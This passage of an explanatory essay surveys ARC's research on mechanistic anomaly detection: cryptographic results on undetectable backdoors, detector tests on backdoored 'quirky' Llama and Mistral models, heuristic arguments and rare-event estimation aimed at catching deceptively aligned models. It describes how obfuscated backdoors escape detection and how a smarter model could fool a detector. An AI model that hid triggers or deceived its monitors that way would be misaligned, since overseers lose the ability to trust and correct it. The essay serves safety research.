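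A defender with realistic computing time can still win if the class is efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general programs of reasonable size. The attacker takes a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, reverses its output on the trigger, and obfuscates the code so that no efficient reader can find the change.

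This doesn't refute the conjecture about mechanisms, because a very short program can recognise the trigger by comparing the input with x*. But a working detector requires finding that program, and the defender can't do so by reading the obfuscated code. Christiano had already made this distinction in 2022, when he said that obfuscation makes a discriminator hard to find but doesn't stop one existing.

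The paper's most encouraging result for MAD concerns decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no tests to an input until they reach an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them needs an unusually long series of tests. The defender can therefore check for a backdoor by counting the tests the tree applied, which takes no longer than running the tree once. This check uses the mechanism behind the answer and requires no learning.

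Backdoors in other classes are harder to detect. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every pattern of inputs at every gate occurs at least one time in eight on random data. A defender looking for rare patterns at individual gates would find nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

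ARC's original motive for studying backdoors was deceptive alignment, with the trigger representing the moment when a model decides that it is safe to misbehave. ARC concedes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that what the results show depends on how well this analogy holds. A deceptively aligned model has no attacker who must make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. Its deception arises from ordinary training, so a defence that trains a new model may reproduce it. However, people can watch a real model being trained, which ARC hopes would help against obfuscation.

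*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger rule depends on how the backdoor was installed. If the attacker can influence training only by labelling examples, the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the training and learn it too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the backdoor worked when the defender could recover its secret key and failed when the key was cryptographically hard to recover. But these proofs assume that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. In MAD, the defender has only trusted cases and may need to catch the model the first time it misbehaves.

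### Tests on language models

Christiano suggested planted backdoors as a first experimental test because they give a model two mechanisms and make it easy to see whether a detector works. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a related design in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The questions covered topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

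The trusted examples given to the detectors came only from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 new names of each kind. An earlier version with only two names was easier, apparently because detectors could detect the name itself.

Most of the detectors measured how far a new case was from the trusted ones. Some compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Others compared estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the answer. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so random guessing would score 0.5.

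| Subject | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best | Llama: average detector | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Among detectors trained on trusted data alone, the best averaged 0.852 across subjects on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Detectors that also saw unlabelled test cases did modestly better. No detector worked for every model and subject. Weak quirks explain some of the failures on Llama, but the sentiment quirk was strong and detectors still did badly on it.

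More detectors of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much. The scores of two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so they mostly made the same distinctions. Detectors based on attention heads gave a more independent signal, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but not yet in high-stakes ones.

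*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a later method that did much better on backdoors. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and records how well each copy reproduces the original's answers to a new input and to the trusted examples. If the answers to two inputs depend on the same mechanism, changes that disrupt one should also disrupt the other, so a low correlation with the trusted examples is a warning. On a standard set of image backdoors, the method had an average defence rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models it consistently scored 0.98 or more on the scale used in the table. It also worked when attackers had disguised the model's activations, which can defeat many older detectors.

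None of these detectors used an explanation in ARC's sense, so their results don't settle whether ARC's method would work. The quirks and backdoors were also planted. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to depend on directions in the weights that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would damage the model's normal performance. That argument might not apply to the kind of schemer Matolcsi describes, because the same reasoning would produce both its good behaviour and its betrayal.

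## What counts as an explanation, and ARC's work on it since 2022

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), ARC divided its plan into three problems: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether the behaviour in a new case happens for the reasons a given explanation describes. It expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. It had no simple reason to think that anyone could find the explanations, so it treated finding them as the main technical risk. ARC has since worked mostly on the first two problems and much less on the check, which a detector would carry out.

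### Independent until someone shows a link

ARC's starting point is its 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument starts with an estimate that treats quantities as independent, then revises it whenever someone points out a connection between them.

Suppose that event A has probability 0.1 and event B has probability 0.2. Without further information, the estimate for both happening is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Now suppose we learn that A and B depend on the same input, which is on a quarter of the time. When it is on, A has probability 0.4 and B has probability 0.5. When it is off, A never happens and B has probability 0.1. The overall probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.2, but the estimate for both happening rises to 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05. The increase of 0.03 is the covariance due to the shared input.

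Since the estimate is a sum, one can keep or drop the shared input as a single term, which ARC needs to form a sub-explanation. Dropping it loses 60% of the behaviour, so a sub-explanation that has to cover 99% must keep it. A much rarer link that added 0.0002 to the estimate would account for only about 0.4% of the behaviour, so a sub-explanation could leave it out. In a deep network, though, later layers combine the terms, so dropping one can change how much the others contribute.

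### Carrying the links through a network

ARC's main tool for networks is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second the variance (or the covariance, for two variables), and the higher ones describe lopsidedness and relationships among three or more variables. When variables are independent, every cumulant involving more than one of them is zero, so presuming independence means setting those cumulants to zero unless one has calculated them.

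The method goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, whose distribution is known.
2. Work out the cumulants of the weighted sums that the next layer's neurons compute. The means and covariances follow exactly from those of the layer before.
3. Estimate what happens when each neuron applies its nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result depends on the whole distribution, so the algorithm approximates it from the cumulants it has kept.
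4. Repeat until the output.

In the same example, suppose A and B equal 1 when they happen and 0 otherwise, and a neuron applies ReLU to A + B − 0.3. That sum has a mean of zero, and its variance is 0.25 if A and B are independent and 0.31 once the covariance is included. If the sum were normally distributed, the neuron's average output would be about 0.199 in the first case and 0.222 in the second. The true average is 0.225. The second estimate is this close partly by luck, since A + B takes only three values and is far from normally distributed, but leaving out the shared input clearly makes the estimate worse.

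Keeping only means and covariances in this way models each layer as a multivariate normal distribution. Adding higher cumulants usually improves the estimate but takes more computation.

ARC calls these estimates mechanistic because they come from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that a function of n bits has an average output of 0, and someone checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed outputs but keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, since there is no structural reason to expect them to be similar. Not generalizing from the sample makes sense for a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well on every input that people test, although it looks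 perverse for an ordinary function.

### Does every surprise have a reason?

If the function returns 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and the estimator would answer 1 once it had the explanation. This expectation applies the no-coincidence principle, a name ARC takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. As Matolcsi states it, every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation that isn't much longer than the statement itself.

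The standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But a number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so if the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all n gives an infinite expected number of pairs. Noticing that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd raises the estimate, just as the shared input did for A and B.

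Matolcsi finds the principle somewhat plausible but dubious. The case that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC looked for a simple reason and couldn't find one. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the reason, which Matolcsi calls awkward for the foundation of an alignment agenda. He also points out that no one has created a formal language for heuristic arguments, though mathematicians have used them for a very long time. ARC's long reply to his post in 2026 doesn't discuss the Hadamard conjecture.

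ARC has also proposed a computational version of the principle. Testing it requires a class of computations for which it is clear what would happen by chance. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar (2025) suggests neural networks whose activation functions average to zero, because the networks' outputs are nearly independent of one another.

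### "Barack" and "Obama"

GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, but no analysis of GPT-2's weights could uncover that reason. Inside the model, the link between the two words is an empirical regularity, a fact learned from data that has no further explanation. Matolcsi thought ARC's project was most likely to fail in handling such regularities. Once ARC accepts that some facts need no explanation, it has to decide which ones. "The model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" is also a regularity in the data, and accepting it without explanation could let a deceptive model go undetected.

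When Matolcsi left in early 2025, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited computing budget and a loss function that rewarded explaining the important things first, rather than draw a sharp line. Matolcsi called the problem of dividing this budget among possible explanations capacity allocation, and he saw no way to solve it. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the loss function rewards deeper explanations, the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything relevant to deception.

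A commenter replied under his post that gradient descent already handles a similar problem. A model trained this way memorises Obama's name and compresses facts about falling fruit, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise and which to compress. The answer was that gradient descent only has to find whatever improves performance. The search for explanations would also have to find a model's scheming, even if it didn't affect performance, while ignoring the many other details that didn't affect it either.

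In its 2026 reply, ARC gives up capacity allocation within the model and holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. ARC had once imagined that a chess program's belief that a queen is worth nine pawns could count as an unexplained fact. ARC now wants to predict from the program's workings how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of beating a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of roughly the same size that captures all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would use more computing time to handle the remaining unstructured detail.

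Empirical regularities then arise only for real-world data. ARC would learn simple facts about the data, take them as given, and use them to explain the model's behaviour. For example, a few parameters can record that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts shouldn't take it as given.

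This is a good answer to the objection that ARC had no principled place to stop explaining. But it makes the first part of the job much bigger, as the reply acknowledges, and ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model. ARC has not tested the idea and wants to explain purely computational systems first. A commenter in the thread, apparently Matolcsi, thanks ARC for the update but reports being too far from the work now to engage with it.

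In a 2026 overview for ARC, written in his own name, Michael Winer adds a reason why sampling the data may be acceptable when sampling the model isn't. Gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people and may have produced a model that fools them, but nobody has optimised nature this way. For example, if inputs follow a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically.

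### Rare events

While the definition of an anomaly remained unclear, ARC also worked on a more concrete use for explanations, low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model will behave in a specified way when that behavior is too rare to show up in random samples. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate on today's inputs might be tiny, but it would rise sharply in 2032.

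In 2024, ARC tested ways to estimate how likely small transformer language models, with one to four layers, were to produce a particular rare output on a specified distribution of inputs. Some methods searched for inputs that led to the rare output, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated to the rare case. Both kinds beat plain sampling, but the search methods did better. These methods are the closest to red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, so the experiments gave no evidence that understanding a model's internals could replace such a search. However, a search may fail if the trigger is hard to find, as the backdoor results suggest it can be. Hilton argues that methods that examine the model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its behaviour.

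*Competing with sampling* illustrates how useful such understanding could be. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition separately. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If a scheming model could bring about all three at once, multiplying their probabilities would give a dangerously low answer, so the explanation has to include that common cause.

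### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It says that for any architecture there is an estimator that can make good use of explanations. Every setting of the weights must have an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights, that lets the estimator meet three conditions for any number k:

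- It takes no more time than running the model k times, up to a constant factor.
- Its average squared error is no larger than the error from averaging k random runs, which is the variance of the output divided by k.
- It is mechanistic.

Under the principle as stated so far, π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore asks for good estimates on average across randomly chosen questions about the same model, so that π has to describe the model's structure. The principle is not fully formal because "mechanistic" has not been defined, but ARC says it has strong enough opinions about what the word means for the principle to guide its research.

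An example shows why an estimator might do as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because two gates share an input, π can include that fact and the estimator can correct for it. If it arises because only the first ten bits matter, π can include that instead, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. If it has time for only 512 of them, it counts the outputs for those and treats the rest as evenly split between 0 and 1, which is still slightly better than sampling.

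So in the worst case, ARC expects only to match sampling. It hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling for every network will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

The principle is useful only if someone can also find π. In ARC's second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes at most a constant factor more time than training does. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

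### Random networks, then trained ones

ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental results. The main experiment used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and averaged results over five random seeds. Cumulant propagation beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. When it estimated how often the output would be extreme, its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is encouraging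 for low probability estimation.

The networks in this experiment were untrained, so they could contain no planning, deception or normal reasons for their behavior. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC says it has a vision for the inductive step, which would cover the changes that training makes, but expects this step to be much more difficult. It has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

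*AlgZoo* describes a collection of small trained networks that ARC practises on, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters. A typical task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The inputs are precisely defined, so empirical regularities don't complicate the work. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, ARC says that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The models that worry Christiano are many orders of magnitude larger.

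ARC plans to watch larger models as they are trained, because obfuscation like that in the backdoor game could make it hopeless to analyse the finished weights. An observer could note each new piece of structure as it formed and pass it to the estimator. The developer would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, without waiting for one to occur in testing.

The plan is still vague about how to turn structure into useful advice for the estimator. Winer's best guess is that the advice should resemble a compressed description of how the network came about. AlphaZero, for instance, learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce it. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so the advice would also need longer programs that run faster.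 Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one.

Matolcsi raised a practical problem with watching training. A developer might keep adapting a base model it had trained years earlier, in which case ARC would have missed most of what it needed to see. He thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

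### Where MAD stands

In Winer's list of what ARC needs, MAD is the only item marked optional. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. But he says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set MAD aside for now while they study why models achieve low loss.

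Christiano's August 2026 post doesn't change this. He wants to use explanations to predict how models will behave in new situations, and then to train against those predictions. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Winer (2026) presented the result on random networks in a September talk, *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons*.

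The newer plan doesn't remove the problem that MAD was meant to solve. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a detector that recognises catastrophes, and *Competing with sampling* concedes that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, ARC suggests estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would go unnoticed even under investigation. The perfect fake diamond poses the same difficulty. ARC has ideas for defining the diamond by what causes the sensor readings, but calls them "far from a complete story".
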